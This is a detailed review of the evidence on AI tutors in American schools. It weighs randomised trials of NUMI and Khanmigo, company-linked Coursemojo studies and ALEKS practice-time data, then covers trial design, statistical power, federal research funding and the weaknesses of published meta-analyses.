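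About a week later, 6,327 of the students took a four-question test without AI. Two questions were on the topic they had practised, and two were on a topic that other students had practised instead. Students with neither AI nor the mastery rule got 39% of the questions on their own topic right and 34% of the others. A lesson of practice therefore raised scores by about five percentage points, and a tutor would probably not add much more than that in the same lesson.

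AI made students slower and more accurate. Among students under the mastery rule, those with AI answered correctly on the next try after 40% of their mistakes, compared with 32% for those without it. But students with AI took almost three minutes longer to reach their next correct answer, so they covered fewer problems before the lesson ended.

AI made no clear difference to test results overall. The most encouraging result is for the first exercise, which nearly everyone reached. Under the mastery rule, 40.2% of students with AI got the matching test question right, compared with 37.0% of those without. A gap that large would occur by chance six to seven times in a hundred, so it just misses the usual 5% cut-off. There was almost no gap on the equivalent question from the topic students hadn't practised, as one would expect if the AI had taught them something.

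Walker and colleagues call the gain under the mastery rule significant in their main text, but it probably isn't. On the two practised questions, students with AI did about two points worse per question than students without it when there was no mastery rule, and about two points better when there was one. The paper's significant result for these questions is the four-point change the rule made to AI's effect.

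The mastery rule alone had no effect on test scores, although it nearly doubled the share of students who got three correct answers in a row, from 30% to 58%. Some of them may have guessed or forgotten the method within the week. A school that judges a program by how many skills its students have "mastered" on screen could easily overestimate how much they have learned.

These results come from a single lesson and a very short test. NUMI also ran slowly early in the week, which probably hurt the students with AI more because their version needed more back-and-forth. Oreopoulos and colleagues had funding from the Smith Richardson Foundation, two Canadian research councils and J-PAL, and none from a company that sells tutoring products.

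### What happened to maths practice after ChatGPT

Researchers can't randomly assign a generation of students to grow up without ChatGPT, so *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) uses ten years of data from ALEKS, a maths program that more than four million students use each year. Students can paste the program's word problems into a chatbot, but problems that ask them to read a graph or draw one on the screen are harder to give to a chatbot. If students let AI do their practice, the time they spend on word problems should have fallen compared with graph problems after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

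That is what happened, at least among older students:

| Students | Change in time on word problems, relative to graph problems, by autumn 2025 |
|---|---|
| Grade 5 | No detectable change |
| Middle school | −9.0% |
| High school | −31.3% |
| College | −26.9% |

Time on graph problems stayed about the same. If a high school student used to spend ten minutes on each kind of problem, a word problem would now take about seven minutes.

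The study's best-known result, a 25% fall in the odds of a correct answer, comes from a placement test that more than 400 American colleges use to choose students' first maths course. This result on learning is based on 6,698 answers that students gave under supervision. The 3.2 million interactions in the review's table are for the analysis of practice time. Many of the test-takers had probably just left high school, so their practice there may have contributed to the result, but for K-12 students the study measures only practice time.

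A 25% fall in the odds is also smaller than it sounds:

odds = chance of a correct answer ÷ chance of a wrong answer

A student who gets 80% of word problems right has odds of 80 ÷ 20, or 4. Reducing those odds by a quarter leaves 3, or three right answers for every wrong one. That is a score of 75%, a loss of five percentage points. A student who started at 50% would drop to about 43%. The margin of error is wide. For the student at 80%, it runs from a loss of less than half a percentage point to a loss of 11 points.

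The comparison assumes that, without AI, word problems and graph problems would have followed the same trend. But before ChatGPT, high school and college students were already getting slower on word problems relative to graph problems, by roughly half a percent a quarter. Because that trend ran opposite to the later drop, correcting for it makes the high school drop larger, at 37%. That's reassuring about the direction of the result, but it also shows that the two kinds of problem can diverge without AI.

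The estimate also assumes that AI did not affect the graph problems. But students can now show a chatbot a screenshot, and some AI agents can operate a browser. If AI has also sped up work on the graph problems, the true effect on practice is larger than the estimate.

Finally, the estimate assumes that nothing else changed for only one kind of problem. The best evidence on this comes from placement tests that students took with and without supervision. Without supervision, they became 11.6% faster on word problems relative to graph problems, and their odds of answering word problems correctly rose by 85%. With supervision, their speed didn't change and their odds of a correct answer fell by 25%. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use explains this reversal. The reversal at least makes a change in the software or the questions an unlikely cause.

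But the two halves of the reversal could have different causes. The unsupervised students presumably used AI during the test. The supervised students may have done worse because they had used AI to do their earlier practice, or because something else had made word problems harder for them. For example, students who missed a lot of school during the pandemic may read less well, which would hurt them more on a word problem than on a graph. The data on correct answers only start in mid-2020, so nearly all the "before" period falls in the pandemic years. AI still seems the most likely explanation, because it also accounts for the drop in practice time. The evidence that students rush their practice is much stronger than the evidence that they learn less from it.

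Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth has been an intern there. But the result is unfavorable to the program, because it implies that ALEKS may credit students with skills they don't have when they use a chatbot to answer.

### A textbook chapter in a laboratory

Learn Your Way, an experimental Google platform, rewrites a textbook chapter to suit a student's grade and interests and adds quizzes, slides, audio and diagrams. *An Experimental Evaluation of an AI-Powered Interactive Learning Platform* (Heldreth, Akrong and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a PDF of the same chapter. The 60 participants were Chicago-area high school students who were each paid at least $115 for a 90-minute session. They had 20 to 40 minutes to study a chapter on the teenage brain.

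Students who used Learn Your Way averaged 9.2 out of 12 on a test immediately afterwards, and those who used the PDF averaged 8.2. On a shorter test three to seven days later, the averages were 4.7 and 4.0 out of 6. The review's table lists the sample as 58 because two students skipped the second test.

These gaps are about half an SD, which would be very large for a school programme, but the evidence for them is thin. Heldreth and colleagues used a one-sided test, which checks only whether Learn Your Way was better. Both results would narrowly miss significance on the usual two-sided test. The Learn Your Way group also studied for longer, averaging 31 minutes against 22 for the PDF group. Study time didn't predict scores within either group, but 30 students are too few to settle whether it mattered. The PDF also had no quizzes, which help people remember a text whether a teacher or an AI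 writes them.

Six of the ten researchers work for Google and the other four for Bold Insight, the firm that recruited the students. Walker and colleagues count this as a study in a US K-12 setting. The students were of school age, but the study didn't take place in a school, and Google doesn't intend Learn Your Way as a classroom product.

### Coursemojo in Tennessee and Texas

The last two of the five studies did take place in schools. Both examine Coursemojo, an AI assistant for middle school English that turns the texts and tasks in a class's own curriculum into interactive exercises, responds to what students write, and shows the teacher what they have misunderstood. One report by LXD Research (2025) covers Sumner County, a district in Tennessee, and a second report by LXD Research (2025) covers Aldine, a large Texas district near Houston. Both compare sixth-graders who used Coursemojo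 in 2024–25 with sixth-graders in the same district who had standard English lessons, but neither study assigned schools at random.

| District | Students | Test | Coursemojo students compared with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumner County | 2,045 in 12 schools | Tennessee state test | 8 points higher (0.12 SD) |
| Sumner County | Same | Aimsweb | 0.10 SD higher |
| Sumner County | Same | TN Ready benchmark | 0.04 SD higher |
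| Aldine | 2,771 in 13 schools | Texas state test | 10.5 points higher |
| Aldine | Same | NWEA MAP | No significant difference |

The effect sizes for Tennessee come from Evidence for ESSA, a website that rates school programs. An effect of 0.12 SD would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 55th, which is a believable gain from a year in a good program.

The Texas result is less reliable than its sample size suggests, because only two schools used Coursemojo and 11 did not. If one of the two had an excellent sixth-grade English team that year, its students would have done well anyway, and testing more children in the same school wouldn't rule out that explanation. The MAP result is also a reason for caution. If students had become much better readers, the improvement should probably have shown up on both tests, unless Coursemojo's exercises fit the state test better.

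According to the Dell Foundation, the pass rate in Aldine's Coursemojo classrooms rose from 50% to 62% over the year, about twice the growth elsewhere in the district. So roughly half of that 12-point rise would probably have happened without the tool.

A year later, the PR Newswire press release *Sumner County Schools Using AI Teaching Assistant Post Strong English Language Arts* (2026) linked better results to "strong implementation" of Coursemojo. This is weaker evidence than the original study, because schools that manage to use a program every week are probably well organised in other ways too.

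LXD Research is a separate firm, but Coursemojo hosts both reports on its website, and the Dell Foundation writes that Coursemojo "ran independent studies" on its partner districts. It seems fair to treat the reports as careful evaluations linked to the company. They are still useful because few companies selling AI to schools have evidence as good.

### Two years with Khanmigo

The longest trial of an AI tutor in American schools isn't among the 52 papers. Oreopoulos and Low ran it in 18 Hamilton County middle schools during the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years. Their paper came out in August 2026, after the update's June cut-off. (The NUMI paper has an August date as well, so the Stanford team may have seen an earlier version of that one.)

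The tutor was Khanmigo, which Khan Academy launched in 2023 to go with its online lessons and exercises. It asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. Students who were behind in maths already had a daily catch-up session of 25 to 40 minutes in groups of about four to eight. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend that session on Khan Academy, where students could open Khanmigo with one click. The other grades continued their usual sessions, which in 14 of the 18 schools included other maths software.

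Students in the chosen grades gained 1.3 percentile points more per term on MAP, a standard test that the district gives three times a year. Over a school year, that is about 0.06 SD, near the bottom of Kraft's medium range. The gain was 0.02 SD in the first year, which could easily be zero, and 0.08 SD in the second, when students practised more. The overall result is borderline significant, since in one of the stricter checks a gap that large would occur by chance 5.1% of the time.

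In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, writes that he wants to "anchor on" a larger gain, 0.14 SD, which is an estimate for students who attended the sessions all year. Students leave the sessions once they catch up, and 40% of the sample had left by the final term. Oreopoulos and Low rightly kept these students in the analysis, since dropping the most improved students would have made the program look worse than it was. To get 0.14, they divided the second-year effect by the share of time that students were in the program, about 60%.

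This is a reasonable way to estimate the effect of a full year. But it uses the better of the two years, and the estimate will be too high if students who left the sessions kept some of the benefit. A district that buys the program for all its struggling students should expect an effect closer to 0.06 or 0.08.

The trial can't separate the effect of the AI from that of Khan Academy's exercises, because the chosen grades got the exercises and Khanmigo together. Indirect evidence suggests that the AI contributed very little to this gain. Eames and colleagues (2026) had earlier estimated that an hour of Khan Academy practice without Khanmigo raises scores by about 0.005 SD on average and 0.009 SD in the most efficient classrooms. Students in the trial practised for about 11 hours in the second year, which at those rates would raise scores by 0.05 to 0.09 SD without any AI. The trial found a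 gain of 0.08 SD. The earlier estimates don't come from random assignment, so they could be off.

Students also hardly talked to it. Oreopoulos and Low matched the messages of 563 students to their exercises in the second year. Nearly all of them (96%) tried Khanmigo at least once. But the typical student sent it nothing on two-thirds of the days they practised, and used it in only 17% of the exercises where they had made a mistake. When they did write, most messages had little maths in them:

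| What students sent | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to Khanmigo's question, such as a number | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", yes or no, or a demand for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

The first row isn't necessarily a bad sign, because Khanmigo asks a lot of questions and a student who types "48" may have thought hard to find that answer. But students ask about the maths or explain it in only about one message in seven.

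In January 2026, Khan Academy made its tutor's chat window open by itself soon after the page loaded, but students sent no more messages than before. Having to open the window was apparently not what had put them off. Students who are lost often can't say what they don't understand, and asking for help in a chat box takes more effort than guessing again.

Khan Academy seems to agree that the old design wasn't working. Oreopoulos and Low report that its leaders have called Khanmigo "a non-event" for most students. Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* describes a new version, planned for all partner districts in summer 2026, that has information on what a student has already mastered and can suggest reviewing an earlier skill. The trial ended before that, so the new version might do better. But NUMI's tutor also offered help without being asked after mistakes, and although 42% of students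 who had it under the mastery rule typed something mathematical in a single lesson, students with the tutor learned only slightly more, if at all.

Results from Tennessee's state test are still to come and could slightly change the findings. Khan Academy assigned each student exercises based on their MAP scores, so the practice may have suited MAP better than other tests. Khan Academy supplied data and advice on its platform but, as Khan notes, did not design or run the trial. The trial had the same funders as NUMI.

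### Studies still on the way

The next large batch of evidence should come from Accelerate, which commissioned evaluations of AI tools during the 2025–26 school year. Together they covered about 21,000 students in 14 states. The tools include Quill, which a teacher in Newark used for reading and writing; Immerse, which a California school used with newly arrived English learners; and Goblins, which middle schools in Arizona used. The announcement on 23 September includes praise from several teachers but no results.

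It does promise a synopsis of every study over the following months, including those with disappointing results. The companies agreed to this before they knew the results, which is valuable because a company that pays for its own study can usually keep quiet about a bad result.

However, the studies are quasi-experiments, not randomised trials. They are designed to meet the second-highest standard of evidence in the Every Student Succeeds Act, the main federal law on schools. They will have the same weakness as the Coursemojo studies, but including more tools and districts should make it easier to see whether a pattern holds.

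Oreopoulos and Low also cite a 2026 experiment by Robinson and colleagues with an AI reading platform in American elementary schools. Students used the platform for only minutes a week, even when time was set aside for it. Encouragement from human tutors raised their use of the platform but not their reading scores. The experiment tested the encouragement, so it doesn't show the effect of the AI itself.

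New trials are appearing faster outside US schools. In December 2026, the AI Hub for Education's *Impact*, a list of randomised trials in the Stanford repository, had 172 entries. None of the five newest took place in a US school. They include one in rural China, one on lesson planning in England and one at a university.

### How many independent trials there are

The answer depends on how strict one is about "independent":

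| Tool | Random assignment | Ordinary school lessons | Separates the AI from the rest of the program | Researchers without ties to the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanmigo | Yes | Yes, for two years | No | Yes |
| NUMI | Yes | Yes, for one lesson | Yes | No, they built it |
| Learn Your Way | Yes | No | No | No |
| Coursemojo (two studies) | No | Yes | No | Doubtful |
| ChatGPT, in the ALEKS data | No | Partly | Only indirectly | No |

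Only the Khanmigo trial meets every criterion except isolating the AI's effect. NUMI's researchers built the tool they tested, but as a research project, so it seems reasonable to count that trial too. That makes two independent randomised trials of student-facing AI in ordinary American classrooms.

The two trials are not very independent. Both took place in Hamilton County middle schools, and they shared two researchers and the same funders. They also overlapped in spring 2026, so some students probably took part in both. The overlap shouldn't bias either result, since each trial had its own random assignment, but two trials in one district are weaker evidence about the country than two trials in different states would be.

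Neither trial found a large gain from an AI tutor over ordinary practice. Neither found the kind of harm GPT Base caused in Türkiye, which is consistent with both tutors being built to hold back answers. The tutors could only help students who stopped to use them, and most Khanmigo students didn't. NUMI students did so more often, and they recovered from mistakes better but got through less work. Both trials covered maths in grades 6 to 8, so they provide little evidence about how high school students use ChatGPT in English classes.

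## Why trials in US schools are scarce and what one requires

A trial that assigns whole schools to use an AI tool or go without it needs about 160 schools to detect a gain of 0.10 SD reliably, and very few districts have that many. The two-year Khanmigo trial was able to use 18 schools because it compared grades within each school, but its result was still borderline. Researchers also need permission, teaching time, students who use the tool, and money, which has been harder to get since the federal government cut its education research office in 2025.

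### Permission and student records

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act generally stops schools from sharing identifiable student records without a parent's written consent. It exempts studies that researchers do for a school to improve teaching, provided the researchers sign an agreement on how they will use the data and when they will destroy it. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires a parent's consent before an app collects personal information from children under 13, including most sixth-graders. Schools can often consent for parents if the company uses the data only for education, but many states have stricter laws.

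None of this forbids a trial, but it takes time. For the Khanmigo trial, Oreopoulos and Low needed approval from the University of Toronto's ethics board, a partnership with the district to set up student accounts, and a data-sharing agreement to get Khan Academy's records. If a study also needs signed forms from parents, the families who return them are rarely typical.

A district's approval doesn't guarantee that its schools will follow the plan. The Khanmigo trial started with 20 schools. Staff at one moved students between grades, which broke the random assignment, and another couldn't staff its catch-up sessions. A third was due to close and left the trial in the second year, when all its students got access to the program. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) report in *Access is Not Enough* that a pilot with 236 students didn't go as planned, so they ran their study in two districts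 the following year.

### The school calendar

Hamilton County scheduled its catch-up maths sessions every day, but schools shortened or cancelled them for assemblies, tests, field trips and staff absences. Schools also needed several weeks each term to test students and sort them into groups. As a result, the trial's five terms had 4, 7, 4, 8 and 8 guaranteed weeks of practice, a total of 31 over two school years, though students often practised in other weeks too. Oreopoulos and Low left out autumn 2024 because the district was switching to a new test and only two guaranteed weeks remained.

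### Students who don't use the tool, and students who already have one

Robinson and colleagues tested an AI reading tutor with students in grades 1 to 5. The plan was for at least two 30-minute sessions a week, and the company behind the platform recommends at least 30 minutes. Students who worked without a human tutor averaged 2.2 minutes a week in one district and 5.2 in the other, and 39% and 47% of them, respectively, never used it.

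The students who used the tutor tended to be higher achievers and were less likely to receive special education. Comparing users with non-users would therefore make the tutor look effective even if it did nothing.

The comparison group causes the opposite problem. By mid-2025, up to 84% of American high school students were using AI for schoolwork, according to the Stanford SCALE Initiative. Researchers can keep a new tutor off the computers in comparison classrooms, but they can't keep students from using ChatGPT on their phones. If students in both groups use AI, the gap between the groups shrinks, whether AI helps or harms learning. This may still be the right comparison for a district, since it wants to know what a tool adds for students who already have ChatGPT, but it can't show how AI as a whole affects learning.

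### Federal research money since 2025

The Institute of Education Sciences (IES), the Education Department's research arm, is the obvious source of money for large school trials and runs the What Works Clearinghouse. Between January 2025 and January 2026, IES lost 170 of its 192 staff, according to *Institute of Education Sciences*, a December 2026 report by GAO, Congress's auditors. The department also cancelled 108 IES contracts. IES has since hired at least nine people, including at least seven it had laid off, but it still has no strategic plan.

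IES closed the 2025 competition for its main research grants without awarding any and held no new research competitions in the 2026 budget year, according to AERA's *IES Resumes Research Grant Competitions for FY 2027* (2026). (AERA is the main association of American education researchers.) In August 2026, IES opened new competitions, but only for researcher training, statistical methods and studies of state data. It planned to open the main research competition in December.

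*After Months of Standstill, Ed. Dept. Announces New Federal Research Funding* (Sawchuk and Lieberman, 2026) puts the planned grants at about $250 million. IES will fund fewer topics than before, but they include reading and STEM (science, technology, engineering and maths), so a trial of an AI tutor could fit. According to The Hechinger Report, it usually takes six to ten months from announcing a competition to choosing the winners. A trial funded this way could hardly start before autumn 2027, and a full year's results wouldn't arrive until well into 2028.

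Congress still gave IES $789.6 million for 2026, according to a letter from Senator Merkley's office (2026), but in August the White House budget office was still holding back more than $450 million of that. *Ed. Dept. Meets Research Spending Deadline* (Lieberman, 2026) reports that IES met the 30 September deadline for spending more than $170 million that would otherwise have expired.

Other funders have paid for the American trials. Accelerate, the Smith Richardson Foundation and a fellowship programme funded Robinson and colleagues. Canadian research councils partly funded the two Hamilton County trials.

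The What Works Clearinghouse has partly recovered. In June 2025 the department planned to bring back the clearinghouse's website and reviewer training, but not its study reviews, according to Youth Today's *Education Department reinstates some research and data activities* (2025). Reviews have since resumed, with 271 new ones between October 2025 and early February 2026, according to IES's *Updated Study Review Protocol and new study reviews available* (2026).

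The loss of a $23.3 million contract to advise the evaluators of federally funded projects directly affects new trials. The department cancelled it less than four weeks after it began, according to IES's *What Works Clearinghouse Supporting and Analyzing Grantee Evaluations (WWC-SAGE)*. The clearinghouse may also change again. According to Chalkbeat's *U.S. Department of Education releases vision for reshaping federal research* (2026), an adviser to the department recommended narrowing it to practice guides and other tools for educators, but the department did not commit to this.

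### Choosing the groups and the test

A district testing whether an AI maths tutor is worth buying would get the most precise answer by randomly assigning individual students to use the tutor or not, because both groups would have the same teachers and classrooms. This works well for a single lesson, as in the NUMI trial. Over a whole year, though, students would share answers and logins, and few teachers would want to plan lessons around a tool that only half the class has.

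Assigning whole classes avoids much of this, but a teacher with one class in each group may carry ideas from one to the other. The Khanmigo trial assigned grades within schools, 28 to the program and 25 to the usual sessions. In most schools, no teacher led sessions for both groups. Assigning whole schools separates the groups most but requires the most students.

The choice of comparison group determines what the result means:

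| What the comparison group gets | What the trial measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Its usual lessons | The whole package, including the exercises and any extra practice | Khanmigo |
| The same software without AI | What the AI adds | NUMI |
| A human tutor | Whether AI can match or improve on a person | LearnLM in the UK |

A district deciding whether to buy a product mostly needs to know how it compares with its usual lessons. If the district already has decent practice software, what the AI adds to that software matters more. When the comparison is with a human tutor, cost matters too. Oreopoulos and Low put the cost of the Khanmigo program at about $15 per student per year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars. An AI tutor that taught a third as much as a human tutor could still be much better value.

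The easiest test to use is one that schools already give. The Khanmigo trial used the district's regular MAP results, so both groups had scores on the same schedule without extra testing. But a general maths test can miss progress on the few topics that a tool covers. NUMI's four-question test matched its lesson closely, but students had little reason to take it seriously. The trial's analysis plan, *NUMI, Mastery Learning, and Short-Duration Math Practice* (2026), proposed checking the results by repeating the analysis without students who answered nothing or finished in under three minutes.

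Students should take the test without AI, preferably more than once. A test a week later shows whether they learned anything, but Barnard and colleagues point out that early gains from other school programmes often fade. They want follow-up at the end of the year, especially for tools that make work easier without making students more capable on their own.

Researchers should also choose their main outcome in advance. The NUMI plan specified one main outcome and six comparisons between groups, with a correction for multiple comparisons. Without that correction, six independent comparisons would have about a one in four chance of producing at least one "significant" result by luck. The plan is dated 9 April, after the lessons had taken place, so it offers less protection than a plan written beforehand.

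### How many students and schools a trial needs

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power with the 5% cut-off for significance, which gives a simple rule:

smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × standard error

The standard error is how far a trial's estimate typically falls from the true effect by chance. An estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be statistically significant. Estimates scatter around the true effect, so for 80% of them to reach that threshold, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 standard errors from zero.

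When researchers assign students individually, the standard error of the estimated effect, in standard deviations (SD), is the square root of (1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of students in the two groups. The study of 24 Canadian programming students that Walker and colleagues include would have had about 12 in each group, giving a standard error of 0.41. The smallest effect it could detect would be about 1.1 SD, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 87th. Almost no educational interventions have effects that large. If a study this small finds a significant effect, the estimate is probably too high, because only an unusually large estimate could have reached significance.

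Assigning whole schools requires a longer formula, because students in the same school share teachers and neighbourhoods and so tend to have similar scores. As a result, 100 students from one school provide much less information than 100 students from 100 schools.

standard error = √[ ρ(1 − R₂²) ÷ (P(1 − P)J) + (1 − ρ)(1 − R₁²) ÷ (P(1 − P)Jn) ]

| Term | Meaning | Value in this example |
|---|---|---|
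| J | Number of schools | 40 |
| n | Students tested in each school | 100 |
| P | Share of schools that get the tool | 0.5 |
| ρ | Intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools | 0.15 |
| R₂² | Share of the variation between schools that earlier scores predict | 0.70 |
| R₁² | Share of the variation between students in the same school that earlier scores predict | 0.50 |

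With these values, the school term in the formula is 0.0045 and the student term is about 0.0004. The square root of their sum is 0.070, so the smallest detectable effect is about 0.20 SD, which is large on Kraft's scale for education.

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from differences between schools, so testing more students in each one barely helps. Doubling the number of students per school to 200 lowers the smallest detectable effect only from 0.197 to 0.192 SD, while doubling the number of schools lowers it to 0.14 SD. Detecting an effect of 0.10 SD takes four times as many schools, or about 160, and detecting 0.06 SD, the average Kraft found in publicly funded trials, would take about 430.

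Without earlier scores, the same 40 schools could detect only effects of about 0.35 SD or larger. This is one reason researchers put so much work into agreements for student records.

A trial needs more schools when fewer students use the tool. If a tutor raises scores by 0.20 SD for students who use it, but only half of them do, the average gain is 0.10 SD and the trial needs 160 schools instead of 40. It also needs 160 if every student in the tool group uses the tutor but half the comparison group gets an equal benefit from a chatbot at home.

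The reading trials had small samples and low use. Based on their standard errors, they could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.24 SD in one district and 0.40 SD in the other. Having a human tutor added only about 22 minutes of reading practice over the whole study in the first district and 98 minutes in the second, which is too little to plausibly produce effects that large.

### Cheaper designs

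Assigning students within a platform is the cheapest way to get a precise answer. If researchers assigned the same 4,000 students individually within their 40 schools, they could detect an effect of about 0.06 SD instead of 0.20. The software can assign students and record every answer, and the comparison group can use the same program with the AI switched off. This method suits questions about features, such as whether a hint should appear before or after a mistake.

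Even so, thousands of students may not be enough for a one-lesson trial. NUMI had almost 1,600 students in each of its four groups at the later test. By the same rule, it could reliably detect only differences of about five percentage points or more on any one question. A lesson of practice raised scores by only about that much, so the AI would have had to double the lesson's benefit for the trial to detect its effect reliably.

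Short trials can make up for this if they are repeated. NUMI needed one 50-minute lesson and a brief test a week later, and the paper came out about five months afterwards. Four trials of the same size and design could together detect a difference about half as large as a single trial could. A district could run one each term without much disruption. A series of single lessons can't show whether students come to depend on a tool, get bored with it or forget what they learned by the end of the school year.

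Quasi-experiments are the usual choice when a district has already bought the product. The Every Student Succeeds Act, the federal schools law from 2015, divides evidence into four tiers:

| Tier | Name in the law | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong | At least one well-designed and well-run experiment |
| 2 | Moderate | At least one well-designed and well-run quasi-experiment |
| 3 | Promising | At least one well-designed and well-run correlational study that adjusts for differences between users and non-users |
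| 4 | Demonstrates a rationale | Research that gives good reason to expect a benefit, plus continuing efforts to study the effects |

The top three tiers also require a statistically significant benefit, so an excellent randomised trial that finds no effect doesn't qualify a product for Tier 1, while a weaker study with a positive result can qualify it for Tier 3. A company that advertises "ESSA Tier 3" may have evidence only of a correlation between using its product and doing well. Under federal guidance, studies for the top two tiers should also have at least 350 students and more than one site, which would exclude many of the studies in the Stanford review.

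Accelerate chose Tier 2 as the standard for its studies, which is probably a good choice for the money. A quasi-experiment doesn't have to keep the tool from anyone, and it can use test scores that districts already have. But it is most vulnerable to the problem Robinson and colleagues found, that stronger students use these tools more. Oreopoulos and Low cite a name for this, the "5 percent problem", because the most impressive results for learning software often come from a small minority of heavy users. Comparing everyone who was offered the tool with similar students who weren't is much safer, though the effect will look smaller.

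### Whether AI changes too fast for long trials

A school-year trial takes at least two years from planning to publication, and the product may be very different by then. Barnard and colleagues argue that schools therefore can't rely only on studies of particular products. They would rather ask whether a tool gives students more of what research already links to learning, such as complex problems, real discussion and time with teachers.

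Products also change during trials. Partway through the trial's second year, Khan Academy changed how Khanmigo opened, so the overall result averages two versions, neither of which was current by the time the paper appeared. Evidence for an established product also rarely carries over to AI features added later, according to EdReports, a reviewer of teaching materials cited by Accelerate.

This is a good argument against waiting three years to learn whether one version of a chatbot makes arithmetic mistakes. It is much weaker for questions about what students can do without the chatbot, because some findings about how students behave seem to hold after a product update. The harm from GPT Base in Türkiye seems to have come from copying, which a more accurate model might make more tempting. And the change to Khanmigo didn't get students to write to it more often.

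Some conclusions don't last, though. By November, the Stanford team's March conclusion about the advantage of tutoring tools over ordinary chatbots needed qualifying, and it took new trials to show this.

IES also wants faster research. In a blog post about its future, it describes quick rounds of developing and testing products, followed by work to find out what works for whom and expand it. This approach suits choices between features, but only long trials can measure how a year of using AI affects students. Researchers can allow for updates during a long trial by assigning schools to a type of tool instead of a fixed version, recording every change to the tool, and testing students each term without access to AI.

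## Why published meta-analyses report large benefits

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one average. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) counts 39 meta-analyses of AI in education, all of which report substantial benefits. The Stanford review found only 52 sound studies, and their results are mixed. The meta-analyses are more positive mainly because they include many weak studies and because studies that found benefits were more likely to be published. In the largest reanalysis, correcting for this publication bias alone cuts the average benefit by about two-thirds.

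### How a meta-analysis combines studies

Large studies usually give more precise results than small ones, so a meta-analysis gives them more weight. In the simplest version:

weight = 1 ÷ (standard error)²

Suppose a study of an AI tutor with 44 students finds a gain of 0.80 SD, and another with 400 students finds a gain of 0.10 SD. Their standard errors are about 0.30 and 0.10, so their weights are about 11 and 100. The plain average is 0.45 SD, but the weighted average is 0.17 SD.

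This version assumes that the tutor has the same true effect everywhere. If the true effect varies between schools, which is called heterogeneity, the usual method adds the variance of the true effects to each squared standard error before calculating the weights. If the true effects have an SD of 0.5, the weights in this example become 2.9 and 3.8, and the average rises to 0.40. The large study loses most of its advantage because a precise measurement in one place is only of limited help in predicting the effect elsewhere. When heterogeneity is high, small studies, which are often less reliable, therefore count for nearly as much as large ones.

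Combining studies reduces chance errors, which tend to cancel out, but not errors that all go in the same direction. If 100 studies each gave the AI group an extra hour of teaching a week, and the extra teaching raised scores by 0.30 SD, the meta-analysis would report a gain of about 0.30 SD with a tiny margin of error, even if the AI had no effect.

The 39 meta-analyses also aren't independent of one another. Those that cover ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, must draw on the same few years of research and probably share many studies. One bad study can skew the results of every meta-analysis that includes it.

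### What O'Neill found when he checked 14 of them

Patrick O'Neill, a professor at Ivy Tech Community College in Indiana, audited 14 of the 39 meta-analyses, examining their statistical methods and a sample of the studies they combined. He concluded in a preprint that none of the 14 gave a valid basis for its claims. None had a clearly defined subject, none did enough to check for publication bias, and the results they combined varied greatly. Ben Williamson of the University of Edinburgh quotes the preprint in his blog post *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*.

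Many of the underlying studies made unfair comparisons or didn't measure learning. In one of Barshay's examples, nursing students who studied for three hours a week with an instructor using AI did better than students who had no study sessions. Another study gave one group video games as well as questions written by AI, and compared it with a group that got neither. A third study found that students felt less anxious after chatting with a bot, a result that shouldn't go into an average of how much students learned.

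O'Neill also found "impossible statistics" and references to papers that don't exist. If ten students each rate a lesson with a whole number from 1 to 5, for example, their average can be 3.4 or 3.5 but not 3.47. Some of the studies cited papers about generative AI supposedly published before the technology was publicly available. O'Neill thinks some of the errors were easy to spot from the abstracts alone, which makes it hard to excuse the reviewers who approved the papers.

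The 14 papers appeared in journals from major publishers, including Springer Nature, Wiley, SAGE and Taylor & Francis. Other publications have cited them more than 3,000 times, and they gain about 200 citations a month.

Justin Reich, who directs MIT's Teaching Systems Lab, went further than O'Neill's audit when he said that "all of these meta-analyses are flawed". The audit covers 14 papers, and the other 25 could be better. But Lawson and colleagues found similar problems in the studies behind two meta-analyses of ChatGPT. Most of the studies did not properly compare students with ChatGPT to students who had otherwise similar teaching, and many had small samples or left out important information about the lessons. So where students with ChatGPT did better, the lessons around it could have been the reason.

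The choice of outcome can also make a harmful tool look good. In the Turkish trial, the plain chatbot raised practice scores but lowered exam scores. A meta-analysis that used the practice scores would count the trial as a success. *Research Syntheses on AI in Education Offer Limited Educational Insights*, a commentary on the recent meta-analyses, treats the choice of outcome measures as a central weakness of the field.

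### The meta-analysis that a Nature Portfolio journal retracted

In May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University published a meta-analysis of 51 studies in *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*, a journal in the Nature Portfolio. They reported that ChatGPT improved learning performance by 0.867 SD, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 81st. This effect is about 14 times the average Kraft found in publicly funded trials of school programmes. According to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026), researchers cited the paper more than 500 times, and people in the education technology business used it to promote AI products.

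Within weeks, Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic, of the Arctic University of Norway, wrote a detailed critique and asked the journal to retract Wang and Fan's paper. They found that Wang and Fan had been inconsistent about how many studies they included and hadn't weighted them properly. The paper's own chart of the results pointed to an average of about 0.5 SD, not 0.867. Wang and Fan had also included a study that another journal had already retracted, mislabelled several others, and accepted some implausibly large results.

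The journal retracted the paper almost a year after publishing it. The retraction notice cites "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" that undermined the editor's confidence in the analysis and its conclusions. It gives no further details, according to a 404 Media report that the National Education Policy Center republished. Wang and Fan did not respond when Springer Nature contacted them.

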